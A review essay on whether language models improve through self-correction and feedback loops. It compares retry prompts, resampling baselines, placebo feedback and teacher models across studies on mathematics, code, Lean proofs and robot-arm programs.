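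The guessing baseline works only for multiple-choice questions. The paper has no equivalent for GSM8K, and it does not compare the corrected answers with fresh attempts checked against the same answer key. Some of the rise from 75.9% to 84.3% may therefore come from real correction, but the experiment cannot show how much.

The fall to 38.1% on CommonSenseQA probably makes GPT-3.5 look worse at checking its answers than it was. The review prompt included the instruction to "find problems with your answer", which implied that something was wrong. But the model received it after right and wrong answers alike, so it was an unconditional retry. Huang and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have pushed the model towards another option, since the wrong options often look relevant. They tried other prompts on GSM8K and still found no improvement. They also argue that searching for a prompt that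 works would bring in outside feedback, because the researcher would need scored examples to choose it.

The criticism of oracle stopping applies to Reflexion's HotpotQA result but not to its programming results, where stopping depended on tests the model wrote itself.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Self-correction requires a model both to find an error and to repair it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested the two separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, and recorded the first wrong step, if any, in each. Human annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on four kinds of puzzle, and a program marked most of the fifth. The best of five models, GPT-4, identified the first mistake, or correctly reported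 that there was none, in only 52.9% of the solutions.

To test repair, the researchers supplied the true location of the error. They cut the solution just before the wrong step, had PaLM 2 generate up to eight replacements for that step, chose one that differed from the original and let the model continue from there. They did not describe the mistake to the model. As a control, they did the same at a randomly chosen step.

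| Wrong answers that became right (%) | True location | Random location |
|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 |
| Matching brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 |

Knowing an error's location clearly helped, but starting again from a random step produced between 29% and 59% of the same gain. Most wrong answers stayed wrong even with the true location. The results support the claim that finding errors was a bottleneck, but they do not show that repair was easy once errors were located.

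The procedure also made some right answers wrong, since a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. Tyen and colleagues deliberately chose a sample in which most answers were wrong. They calculate that, on the shuffled-objects task, the method would raise accuracy to 68.6% for a model that starts at 50%, but lower it to 92.8% for a model that starts at 99%. A feedback loop that looks useful on a sample of mostly wrong answers can therefore harm a model that is usually right.

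Tests can show that a program is wrong without showing why. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, had GPT-4 read an error message, explain what was wrong with its program and write a repair. They then replaced GPT-4's explanations with those of 16 human participants. The participants wrote two explanations for each of 40 failed programs, and GPT-4 wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. With the human explanations, the share of repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6% overall, and from 3.7% to 14.7% on the hardest problems.

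GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the humans. Only two of the human explanations contained code or pseudocode, so GPT-4 was not simply copying a solution. But some participants gave a targeted hint by suggesting a completely different approach to the problem. The 52.6% therefore measures what GPT-4 could do with a programmer's help, and the 33.3% better indicates what it could do with test output alone.

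### Reflection against fresh attempts at equal cost

Olausson and colleagues also asked whether repair was a better use of computing power than writing new programs. They compared each repair loop with the same number of independent programs from the same model. Both methods used the full set of tests to recognise a success, so neither had an advantage in that step.

The result depended on how the loop divided its budget between first attempts and repairs. On the APPS programming problems, GPT-4 did 1.05 times as well as fresh sampling when it wrote ten programs and repaired each one once, but only 0.97 times as well when it wrote two programs and tried ten repairs of each. Varied first attempts were more useful than many repairs of the same program, probably because they were more likely to include one that was nearly right. These figures count programs but not explanations, which slightly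 favours repair, although the researchers found similar trends when they counted all the tokens.

In *Are Retrials All You Need?* (April 2025), Potamitis and Arora made a similar comparison with a fixed dollar budget. They tested GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B with four methods: plain prompting, chain-of-thought prompting (asking for step-by-step reasoning), Reflexion, and Tree of Thoughts (exploring and comparing several partial solutions). After a wrong answer, the software reran the method until it succeeded or the money ran out.

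Within this budget, chain-of-thought prompting with retries generally did better than the elaborate loops. It solved 94% of the puzzles in Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24. When sampling was more random, GPT-4o-mini solved all 100 puzzles with half the budget. However, Potamitis and Arora expect Reflexion and Tree of Thoughts to overtake the simpler methods on HumanEval with a larger budget.

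In "retrials without feedback", the model sees no feedback, but the software still needs a verdict on each answer to know when to retry. In Game of 24, anyone can check whether an expression equals 24, so the verdict would be available in real use. In HumanEval, the verdict comes from tests. In HotpotQA, it comes from the hidden answer key, and Potamitis and Arora acknowledge that a user could not check such answers directly. The HotpotQA scores are therefore pass@k scores with a limit on cost. They are useful for comparing methods, because every method had the same key, but they overestimate how often a user would get the right answer.

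### What changed with reasoning models

The early experiments used models that typically wrote a short solution and stopped. A reasoning model reasons at length before it answers, often checking and revising its work along the way. Some self-correction now happens inside the first attempt, which leaves less for a later prompt to add.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measures a "blind spot" in which a model can correct an error in a user's message but not the same error in its own output. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Non-reasoning models improved greatly when the researchers added the word "Wait" after the error. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, close to the 91% of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-14B's rose from 12% to 87%. "Wait" contains no information about the task, so these models could already correct the errors but did not do so by default. The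 test provides little evidence about the risk of spoiling correct answers, because the researchers had planted errors in the outputs.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) finds that adding self-correction methods brings only marginal gains for DeepSeek-V3, and suggests that the model already corrects itself while it reasons. However, the paper classes DeepSeek-V3 as a reasoning model, whereas *Self-Correction Bench* treats a version of it as a non-reasoning model. The marginal gains may also reflect the model's high initial scores.

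A general request to revise does little even when there is plenty of room for improvement. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in fields including law, mathematics and the humanities. A second model marked each answer against a checklist of about ten items. Over five turns without feedback, the scores of commercial reasoning models changed by −0.8 to +2.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and reached only 31.3%.

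When Lee and colleagues told the models which checklist items they had missed, most of the large models scored above 90% within five turns. Claude Opus 4.1 gained almost 80 percentage points and reached 98.4%. The researchers conclude that the models can revise well but struggle to identify what needs revising. The results fit that conclusion, but the feedback also revealed the marking scheme. The researchers based most of the checklists on reference answers, so an unmet item could contain part of the expected answer. The 98.4% therefore overstates what Claude could do alone or with ordinary criticism from a user.

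Newer models do better when they can check their own answers. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models a second pass without outside feedback. One task was SAT, in which the model must set each variable to true or false to make a logical formula true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, DeepSeek V3.1 from 78.6% to 92.7% and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. The second pass spoiled at most 2.1% of the answers for any model.

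Other tasks showed smaller gains and more damage. On multiple-choice questions from the reasoning benchmark BBEH, Haiku corrected 12.75% of its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so its score fell slightly. In the word game Codenames, it changed its clue in about 99% of turns and also did worse. The average gain was larger on the kinds of BBEH question whose answers other AI models had judged easier to check.

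*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) also reports mixed results, this time for small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. A revision raised one model's score from 66.6% to 77.8% on a causal reasoning test, but lowered another's from 85.4% to 83.6% on yes-or-no questions.

The claim that models cannot correct their reasoning without outside feedback is therefore too broad for current systems, which can do so on some tasks, especially where checking is easy. But Stav and colleagues did not compare the second pass with a fresh attempt that used similar computation, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation. Their experiments also do not cover the strongest models of late 2026.

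### A loop whose gains came mostly from planning

A feedback loop can raise an agent's score even if its retry step does almost nothing. *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* (Chen and Arifuzzaman, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on data preparation, where an agent turns raw files into tables for analysis. The files had hidden problems, such as missing coverage or inconsistent units, and the agent had to produce correct data and report the problems it found.

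The researchers put the agent into a four-stage scaffold that does not use the answer key. Haiku first plans by listing the goals, the likely files and the topics the answer should cover, and then does the task. In the third stage, a model reviews the answer and a program checks its format. If the answer fails, the scaffold either sends it back with corrections or refers it to a human.

The average score rose from 0.71 to 0.90, and the share of hidden problems that Haiku reported rose from 74% to 90%. Chen and Arifuzzaman then identified why the score improved.

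| Source of the change | Effect on score | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Planning before the attempt | +0.103 | 57% |
| More tolerant reading of submitted answers | +0.087 | 48% |
| Self-critique and retry | +0.011 | 6% |
| Tasks on which the scaffold did worse | −0.019 | −10% |

The second row concerns a formatting fault. In 15% of its runs without the scaffold, Haiku wrapped an otherwise acceptable answer in an extra layer of formatting, and the original software rejected it. The new scaffold could read these answers, so this part of the gain came from correcting an underestimate of what Haiku could already do, not from self-correction.

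The exact shares are uncertain because Chen and Arifuzzaman estimated them from transcripts and did not test the scaffold with each stage removed in turn. They could rescore only about 30% of the runs with formatting failures, and their wider estimate is that tolerant reading accounts for between 14% and 71% of the gain. The scaffold did not help the two weaker models they tried, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Retries may also have contributed little because the feedback was weak, since the reviewer saw only the submitted answer and a format check. Chen and Arifuzzaman suggest that the reviewer should also run tests on the data.

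### What the comparison leaves out, and the case for verdicts

A before-and-after score does not show what would have happened without the feedback. The net change can also hide how many answers went from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. In Stav and colleagues' test on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 34.2% to 35.4%. It corrected 10.6% of the answers and spoiled 9.3%. If the model had resampled every answer from the same distribution, these two figures would be equal on average, so the result is hard to distinguish from resampling.

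Defenders of feedback loops can reply that many real settings do supply a verdict. Huang and colleagues accept this and recommend using valid outside feedback, such as code execution, when it is available.

The reply depends on how good the checker is and whether the user has it. Olausson and colleagues warn that real software often lacks complete specifications and tests for each piece of code. Reflexion's results on MBPP show that an agent's own tests may not adequately replace them.

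## Placebo-controlled experiments on code, proofs and robot programs

Medical researchers give some patients a dummy pill because patients may improve for reasons unrelated to the drug. In 2026 several researchers tested retry prompts in the same way, with placebo feedback and fresh runs as controls. Verma did this for short programs. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) did it for mathematical proofs, and *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) did it for programs that control a robot arm.

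### What each control arm measures

Experimenters call each version of the retry prompt an arm. The difference in score between two arms shows the effect of the extra material in one of them.

| Arm | What the model sees | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | The original task | A single attempt | The extra attempts |
| Failure notice alone | The task and a statement that an earlier attempt failed | Resampling | The verdict |
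| Failed attempt plus notice | The task, the notice and the model's own failed attempt | Failure notice alone | Seeing the failed attempt |
| Wrong feedback | The task, the notice, the failed attempt and an error from another problem | Failed attempt plus notice | The presence of text that looks like feedback |
| Correct diagnostic | The task, the notice, the failed attempt and its own error | Wrong feedback | Whether the feedback fits the failure |
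| Static guidance | The task and fixed advice | Resampling | The advice |

The first five differences add up to the total gain of a feedback loop over a single attempt, though some of them can be negative. If seeing the failed attempt does harm, a correct diagnostic may look valuable only because it undoes that harm. To find out whether the loop is worth running, an evaluator has to compare the correct-diagnostic arm with resampling.

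A placebo message can also have effects of its own. In an early version of Aphale and Singh's experiment, generic instructions of the same length as the real feedback lowered the recovery rate by 29.8 points compared with resampling. By contrast, Li and Li doubled the number of problems solved, from 15 to 30, by putting a sentence of random words in front of a bare request for a proof. A difference between feedback and a single placebo may therefore be due more to the placebo than to the feedback.

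The arms need equal budgets in tokens as well as in attempts, because a repair prompt contains earlier attempts that the model has to process again each time. In Li and Li's longest experiment, a repair attempt by the model Qwen used about 9,100 input tokens on average, compared with 115 for a fresh attempt. Counting input and output together, one repair attempt used almost as many tokens as four fresh ones. If only the tokens are matched, however, the fresh arm makes more attempts and uses the checker more often, which may take far more resources for a robot than for a proof. Reporting both comparisons is safest, as Li and Li do and as Aphale and Singh do.

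All three studies counted a task as solved once a checker accepted an attempt. A user would have the proof checker, but not Verma's scoring tests or the exact object positions that the robot simulator used to judge success. The scores for code and robots are therefore higher than what a user would get, but comparisons between arms are still fair.

### Short programs: the cost of seeing a failed attempt

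Verma tested three Qwen2.5-Coder programming models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model wrote one program for each of the 378 short Python tasks in the MBPP+ benchmark, then had up to eight retries on any task it failed.

| Tasks solved (%) | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Resampling | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
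| Failed program plus notice | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program plus test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| Failed program, test output and a written diagnosis by the model | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

For the smallest model, resampling raised the score by 18.3 points over a single attempt, while feedback raised it by 12.2, a gain that would look like a success in a before-and-after study. Showing the model its failed program reduced the gain from resampling by 6.1 points, and adding the test output recovered none of that loss. With the larger models, the test output added 2.6 and 0.8 points to the placebo score. Neither difference was statistically significant, even though the feedback leaked inputs from the scoring tests.

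Resampling also used the fewest output tokens at every model size, partly because it succeeded sooner and stopped. With the smallest model, it used 63,000 tokens, while the arm with written diagnoses used 345,000. About half of the possible gain came within the first two retries.

Verma attributes the penalty to anchoring, which he measured by scoring the textual similarity of consecutive attempts from 0 to 1. Showing the model its failed program raised the average similarity by 0.30 to 0.38. Under resampling, 2–14% of retries were nearly identical to the previous program (similarity above 0.95), compared with 33–68% when the model saw its own program. Asking for a written diagnosis reduced near-copying by about a third. Of the arms that showed the failed program, this one performed best or tied for best, but it used more resources than resampling and had no clear advantage over it.

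Longer prompts might also have distracted such small models, so Verma added two solved programs from other tasks to the prompt. This made no detectable difference, and the data rule out an effect larger than about 3.5 points in either direction. The harm therefore seems to come specifically from the model's own failed program.

At 7 billion parameters, the penalty for seeing the failed program shrank to 1.9 points, too little to distinguish from zero, although anchoring was about as strong as in the smaller models. Verma's explanation is that a better model's failed program is a better starting point, so staying close to it does less harm. Across six configurations from two model families, the penalty and the success rate of the first attempt had a correlation of 0.96.

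Part of that correlation arises because weaker models fail more tasks, so the same harm per failed task lowers their total scores more. Dividing each penalty by the share of tasks the model retried removes this effect. The loss is then 14–18% of failed tasks for the four configurations with up to 3 billion parameters, 11% for DeepSeek-Coder at 6.7 billion and 7% for Qwen at 7 billion. The adjusted penalty is still smaller for the two larger models, but it shows no clear relationship with ability among the smaller ones.

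### Separating the notice from the program

Verma's placebo contained both the failed program and the notice of failure, so either could have caused the harm. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, separated the two in an experiment with three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment covered 290 cases in which a model had already failed a short programming task eight times. Each arm allowed four new attempts, and an attempt succeeded only if it passed both the public and the hidden tests.

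| What the prompt added to the task | Cases solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 26 |
| Failure notice | 23 |
| Failure notice and failed program | 8 |
| Failure notice, failed program and generic bullet points | 11 |
| Failure notice, failed program and failed tests | 26 |
| Failed tests only | 15 |

The notice told the model that its solution had failed and asked for "a corrected, different solution". The notice alone made no clear difference. Adding the failed program cut the number of solved cases from 23 to 8, which supports Verma's view that the program causes the harm. İşcan is more cautious because adding the program also made the prompt much longer.

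Unlike in Verma's experiment, real test results clearly beat the placebo, by 26 cases to 11. But they only brought the total back to that of resampling. The two methods solved largely different cases, with 20 solved only with the feedback and 20 only by resampling.

Two further comparisons gave little support for the advantage of real test results. In a separate sample of 60 cases, the generic bullet points did slightly better than the real results. In a follow-up on 69 cases where the earlier program had passed at least a third of the public tests, the real results led to success in one more case than the placebo.

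A later paper by the same researcher, İşcan's *Form, Not Content?* (2026), credits the content of feedback only if the feedback first beats a baseline without it and then beats a placebo with the same form. In 40 hard cases, the models solved 10 when prompts included information about errors and 12 when that content was removed. İşcan also trained small add-ons to the models on error information. The models solved 8 cases with these add-ons, the same as without them, and 10 with add-ons trained on errors matched to the wrong tasks. These results give no sign that the error information helped, but the numbers are too small to show that the methods are equally good, and the successes only had to pass the public tests.

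Small tool-calling models similarly tend to repeat a call they have just seen fail. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) used a failed call that wasn't the model's own as a placebo, and found that this removed most of the effect. The paper suggests the rest remained because the substitute shared most of its text with the call under test.

### Proofs: a useful error message and no gain over starting afresh

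Li and Li used Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They tested Qwen3.6-27B, a general model whose reasoning mode they switched off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which is specialised in proofs. The problems came from MiniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics, and Qwen had rarely solved them in an earlier screening.

For each problem and model, the researchers chose one failed proof and used it in every arm that showed the model its own proof, so those arms all started from the same mistake. In an ordinary retry loop, each arm produces its own new errors, so later attempts start from different mistakes. Each model wrote four independent proofs for each version of the prompt, and a problem counted as solved if at least one was valid.

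| What the prompt added to the theorem | Qwen, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 29 |
| Instruction to write a correct, complete proof | 45 | 34 |
| Instruction and failure notice | 33 | 35 |
| Instruction, notice and own failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Instruction, notice, own failed proof and its error | 40 | 12 |
| Instruction, notice, own failed proof and a similar error from another problem | 27 | 12 |
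| Instruction, notice and another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |
| Instruction, notice and the correct error, without the proof | 41 | 30 |
| Instruction, notice and a similar error from another problem, without the proof | 47 | 32 |

When the failed proof was in the prompt, the correct error message clearly helped Qwen, but not enough to match its result with the instruction alone. Qwen solved 45 problems with the instruction alone and 18 with the notice and failed proof added. Adding the correct error message raised the number to 40, while a similar message from another problem raised it only to 27.

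The error message had no such benefit when Qwen was not shown the failed proof. Qwen solved 41 problems with the correct message and 47 with a wrong one of similar type and length, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An error message helps a model correct a particular text, and here Qwen did at least as well without that text. Feedback can therefore improve repair even when repair does no better than a fresh start, which fits Olausson and colleagues' earlier results on code.

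Qwen solved 40 problems with repair and 45 with fresh attempts, a difference that could be due to chance. The two arms also produced almost the same number of valid proofs, 106 and 110 out of 668. DeepSeek-Prover did clearly worse with repair, solving 12 problems compared with 34 with fresh attempts.

The choice of baseline could have reversed the conclusion for Qwen. Qwen solved only 15 problems with the bare request to complete the Lean code, so using that request as the baseline would have credited repair with 25 extra problems. A one-sentence instruction to give a correct, complete proof was enough to produce most or all of that gain. Wording affected the other arms too. Qwen solved 46 problems with the failure notice but not the instruction, and 33 with both. A resampling baseline should therefore use the best neutral wording the evaluator can find.

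Thirty of the problems contained notation that the checker could no longer read, so they could not be solved with any prompt. They lower every score in the table, but removing them does not change the comparisons.

### Copying and obsolete syntax

Both models often resubmitted the proof they had just been told was wrong. Qwen copied it exactly, apart from comments and spacing, in 16.6% of its attempts, and DeepSeek-Prover did so in 60.8%. When Li and Li showed the models a failed proof of another theorem instead, they reproduced their own earlier proofs in only 0.6% and 1.6% of attempts, and their success rates returned to about the level seen with the failure notice alone. The harm therefore came from showing a model its own failed attempt at the same problem, rather than from including any failed proof in the prompt.

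The copying rates do not prove that copying caused the failures. When Qwen received the correct error message, its exact copies fell from 111 to 76 and its valid proofs rose from 36 to 106, while close copies stayed about as common. The message seems to have affected what Qwen changed in the old proof more than whether it used the old proof.

Much of Qwen's improvement came from fixing proofs written in Lean 3 syntax, which the Lean 4 checker rejects. Fifty of its failed proofs had this mistake.

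| Problems solved by Qwen | Obsolete syntax, of 50 | Other failures, of 117 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 31 | 14 |
| Own failed proof | 8 | 10 |
| Own failed proof and a similar wrong error | 15 | 12 |
| Own failed proof and its correct error | 25 | 15 |

Seeing an old proof led Qwen to keep writing in Lean 3. The Lean 3 keyword "begin" appeared in 73.5% of its attempts after it saw one, compared with 32.5% when it saw only the instruction and the notice. The correct error message pointed to the obsolete keyword, and 17 of the 22 problems recovered with that message involved this kind of failure. Li and Li defined this group after running the experiment, so the split is exploratory, but it suggests that the headline result depends on a mistake that is easy to identify and fix. For other failures, Qwen solved only three more problems with the correct error message than with a wrong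 one.

In 18 of DeepSeek-Prover's failed proofs, the checker reported an unknown name. All 18 names had existed in the 2024 version of Lean's mathematical library, but the library's maintainers had since changed them. The error messages were accurate but did not include the new names, so the model may have been unable to act on them.

### Sixty-four attempts and equal token budgets

Four attempts might be too few for feedback to help, so Li and Li ran a longer experiment, with up to 64 attempts per run and ten runs per problem. Each model had its own set of 11 problems. The repair prompt kept as many recent failures as would fit.

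Qwen's success rate was 62.8% with fresh attempts, 44.5% when it saw its failed proofs and their errors, and 22.7% when it saw the failed proofs alone. DeepSeek-Prover's was 75.3% with fresh attempts and 24.5% when it saw its failed proofs, with or without the errors. The gap between Qwen's 62.8% and 44.5% is uncertain because there were only 11 problems.

Equal token budgets made repair look worse. With 200,000 tokens per run, counting both input and output, Qwen solved 63% of its problems when it started afresh and 37% when it used repair. This gap was significant in one statistical test but not in another. DeepSeek-Prover solved 90% when it started afresh and 16% when it used repair.

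Counting only the tokens that the model writes favors repair, because it leaves out the long history in the prompt and because Qwen's repair attempts were shorter than its fresh ones. With 20,000 such tokens per run, Qwen solved about 36% of its problems with either repair or fresh attempts. At 5,000 tokens, DeepSeek-Prover still did much worse with repair, solving 13% compared with 41% for fresh attempts.

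### Robot programs: the same advice works for different failures

Aphale and Singh had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write Python programs that make a simulated robot arm lift or stack cubes. They collected 252 failures and allowed up to five retries for each, resetting the scene to its starting state every time. After a failure, software assigned one of 14 labels and looked up a short text for that label. For example, the text for a grasp that failed to secure the cube was an instruction to move the gripper to the cube's centre before closing it. The model then wrote a new program without seeing the old one.

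| Retry prompt | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Feedback for the actual failure | 85.3% |
| Feedback for a different failure on the same task | 86.1% |
| One fixed text for each task | 86.1% |
| Resampling | 68.3% |
| Rules repeated from the original prompt | 61.1% |
| Failed program, matched feedback and a request to edit | 21.4% |

Matched feedback beat resampling by 17.1 points. The margin was 15.9 points when each run had a budget of 2,000 tokens, and 14.7 points with 5,000. Feedback for a different failure worked just as well, so these gains are not strong evidence that the model was learning from its failures. Aphale and Singh made 627 such substitutions, each with a different label from that of the failure the model had just produced.

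This is probably because all the texts for a task concern the same few steps. A program that stacks cubes has to find a cube, move the gripper to it, close the gripper, lift the cube and place it. Reminding the model to lift the cube can help the next program even if the last one failed at the grasp. One fixed text did as well as any selection based on failures, which suggests that the texts worked as reusable task guidance, a form of static guidance. Matching may still help a little, because the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 6.3 points in favour of the mismatched texts to 4.8 points in favour of the matched ones. The labels were also coarse, and a more detailed diagnostic might help more.

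If the advice does not depend on the failure, the evaluator can give it before the first attempt. Aphale and Singh did this on 700 new scenes.

| | First attempt | Within six attempts | Tokens per solved scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance from the start | 36.9% | 92.4% | 2,087 |
| Matched feedback after failures | 19.3% | 89.6% | 2,578 |
| Resampling | 19.3% | 73.1% | 3,623 |

The guided prompt nearly doubled the first-attempt success rate. Its final score differed from that of matched feedback by only 2.9 points, which was not statistically significant. The guided prompt also contained longer general instructions and a line about an earlier failure that had not happened, so the advice may not account for all of the improvement.

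The 19.3% success rate on the first attempt underestimates what the model can do with a well-written prompt, which is why Kamoi and colleagues ask for the best possible initial responses. The 85.3% recovery rate overestimates how often the model could recover by itself, because people put some of the necessary knowledge into the templates.

Guidance can also be wrong for the task. To put a nut in place, the robot needed to hold it by the rim, but the template for a failed grasp recommended the centre. Matched feedback recovered 82.5% of 40 failures, while resampling recovered 97.5%, a difference that tests on cubes alone would have missed. The model was about as likely to write a valid program in either case, which is consistent with it having followed bad advice.

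The editing arm had by far the lowest recovery rate, at 21.4%, even though it included matched feedback. This result fits the evidence on anchoring from code and proofs. It is weaker evidence than Li and Li's, because the prompt both showed the old program and asked the model to revise it, and Aphale and Singh did not test the two changes separately.

### Where the experiments disagree

Verma found no measurable value in test output, whereas Li and Li found that the correct error helped Qwen recover 22 problems. The two results are closer than they seem, because DeepSeek-Prover gained nothing from its errors and most of Qwen's gain came from fixing obsolete syntax. On Qwen's other failures, the correct error had only a small and uncertain advantage, similar to Verma's result. This suggests that a diagnostic helps when it points to a mistake that the model can fix but would otherwise repeat.

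Aphale and Singh also found feedback that beat resampling by a wide margin, which neither Verma nor Li and Li did. Their prompts differed in leaving out the failed program and including advice written by people. Leaving out the failed program probably doesn't explain the gain by itself, because İşcan tested diagnostics without it, as did Li and Li, and neither study found an advantage over fresh attempts. The advice is therefore the more likely source. The robot templates contained instructions for the model, whereas a test result describes what happened, so the templates were closer to hints.

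Putting the model's own failed attempt back into the prompt did not clearly improve on resampling in any of the experiments. In Verma's best case, the 7-billion-parameter model with a written diagnosis scored 0.8 points higher than with resampling, a statistical tie, and İşcan's best case was an exact tie.

### Stronger models and longer tasks

These experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters on short tasks. At that largest size, Aphale and Singh found that matched feedback and resampling each recovered the same 52 of 55 failures, so the comparison could hardly have shown a difference between them. Li and Li switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, and a model that reasons before it answers might avoid copying a failed proof. But when Gu and colleagues tested reasoning models, fresh sampling still did better overall, which suggests that reasoning does not eliminate the problem.

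A fresh start also throws away more on a long task. An agent can rewrite a ten-line program quickly, but it may have used most of its budget learning how a robot or a large program behaves. In *LEAF* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, agents that restarted without any memory recovered from 14 of 57 failures within three attempts. Those that kept earlier camera images and verdicts recovered from 22, those that kept readings of the robot's position and movement from 29, and those with the full history from 36. An agent may learn from the readings how far its last movement missed, much as the Reflexion agent learned from its notes where the lamp was. The experiment did not test agents with an irrelevant history, so it cannot separate the effect of the memory's content from that of its form.

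In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), an agent that repairs real Python bugs also did better with memory. It fixed about 39% of the bugs when the retry included the history of the failure, compared with 30% when it retried from the original prompt. The history did not help the agent find the right place in the code. The gain was about what one would expect from the agent making edits more often, since 31% of the retries from the original prompt ended without one. The prompts with memory also began by stating that the previous attempt had failed, and this statement alone may have led the agent to edit more often.

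Other tests found small or no effects from clearing the history. *Escalate on Failure* (2026) lets a model answer programming exercises quickly, then switches on its reasoning mode. Two runs that started a new conversation at the switch solved 222 and 219 exercises, while three that kept the failed attempts in the conversation solved 215 to 217. The paper calls this a likely but modest benefit. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), with 20 attempts per condition, a fresh context changed how agents failed but did not make them succeed more often.

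Summaries of a failure can preserve the mistake that caused it. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents played visual puzzles through a screen and wrote notes before retrying one about unscrewing bolts. In all 24 sets of notes, the agents blamed the execution or what they had been able to see, such as a missing screenshot. In 15 sets, they advised continuing with the failed plan or testing it again, and they did not propose a different plan in any of the 24.

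Larger models also vary in how readily they repeat themselves. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) changed the environment of command-line agents so that familiar methods stopped working, then counted how often an agent repeated a failed strategy or changed it only superficially. GPT-5.5 did so in 9.8% of runs and Grok-4.20 in 40.7%. After one such repeat, GPT-5.5 made another at the next step 9% of the time, compared with 45% for Grok-4.20 and 50% for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. These figures don't show whether a fresh start would have done better, which an evaluator could test by adding a resampling arm for each model.

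## Experiments with a separate model as teacher

Several research groups have used a second language model as a teacher, to find mistakes in a student model's work and suggest a better approach. The teacher writes feedback after each failed attempt. Researchers can change one model while keeping the other fixed, and they can choose whether the teacher knows the answer.

### Thirteen students and thirteen teachers

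Cupiał and colleagues used thirteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, with between 1 billion and 120 billion parameters. They tested all 169 pairings of teacher and student, including each model as its own teacher, on four task sets: olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH), competitive programming (Codeforces), language puzzles that require learning new rules (BBEH Linguini) and grid puzzles with a hidden rule (ARC-AGI-1).

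The student had up to ten attempts at each task. After a wrong answer, the teacher had to explain the most important mistake without giving the final answer. Teachers did not receive the correct answers, but on Codeforces they saw test results, and on ARC-AGI-1 they saw a report on what was wrong with the submitted grid. In a comparison arm without a teacher, the student received only an automated instruction to revise and correct its previous solution.

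| Points gained between the first and tenth attempts | Unguided | Self-feedback | Average teacher | Best teacher | Unguided gain as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 20.7 | 24.7 | 28.3 | 36.9 | 56% |
| Codeforces | 17.8 | 23.8 | 27.2 | 35.1 | 51% |
| BBEH Linguini | 7.6 | 9.1 | 10.7 | 17.6 | 43% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 17.8 | 23.1 | 50% |

The best teacher added between 10 and 17 points to the unguided gain. Self-feedback added between 1.5 and 6 points, and its effect varied greatly between models. On Omni-MATH, self-feedback produced a larger gain than unguided retries for seven students and a smaller gain for the other six.

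The first five attempts accounted for 71–87% of the total gain. The second attempt, the first with feedback, accounted for 31–58% on its own.

### Does half of the gain come from retrying?

The last column of the table suggests that students would have made about half of the gain without a teacher. On Omni-MATH, the true share is probably higher.

Cupiał and colleagues chose the best teacher for each student after seeing the scores, so luck inflates the best-teacher gain. Even if all thirteen teachers were equally good, the highest score on 512 mathematics problems would typically be up to about 3.6 points above the average by chance. Subtracting 3.6 points from the gain raises the unguided share from 56% to 62%. But the teachers did differ in quality. Gemma4-26B was the best choice for ten of the thirteen students on Omni-MATH, which luck alone would be unlikely to produce. Comparing with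 the average teacher avoids the selection problem and gives an unguided share of 65–73% across the four task sets, but that average includes some very weak teachers that nobody would choose.

The unguided arm may also underestimate what students can do alone, because it kept the failed solution in the prompt and asked for a revision, which invites anchoring. No arm used fresh runs. The self-feedback results on Omni-MATH suggest that something held some students back. Qwen3.5-9B gained 24.6 points unguided and 53.1 with its own feedback, although that feedback contained no outside knowledge. Taking the better of these two arms for each student gives an average gain of 27.1 points, or 73% of the best-teacher gain. Choosing the better arm after the fact also inflates this figure, and self-feedback uses extra computation, but none of the gain depends on another model.

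Every arm used oracle stopping, so the unguided gain includes the effects of the verdict, the extra attempts, and seeing the failed attempt.

The ARC-AGI-1 figure is also less trustworthy because Gemma4-31B solved 10.5% of the puzzles on its first try in the unguided arm and about 53% in the other two. The model had received no feedback by then, so something else must have differed between the runs. The share stays at 50% when this model is left out.

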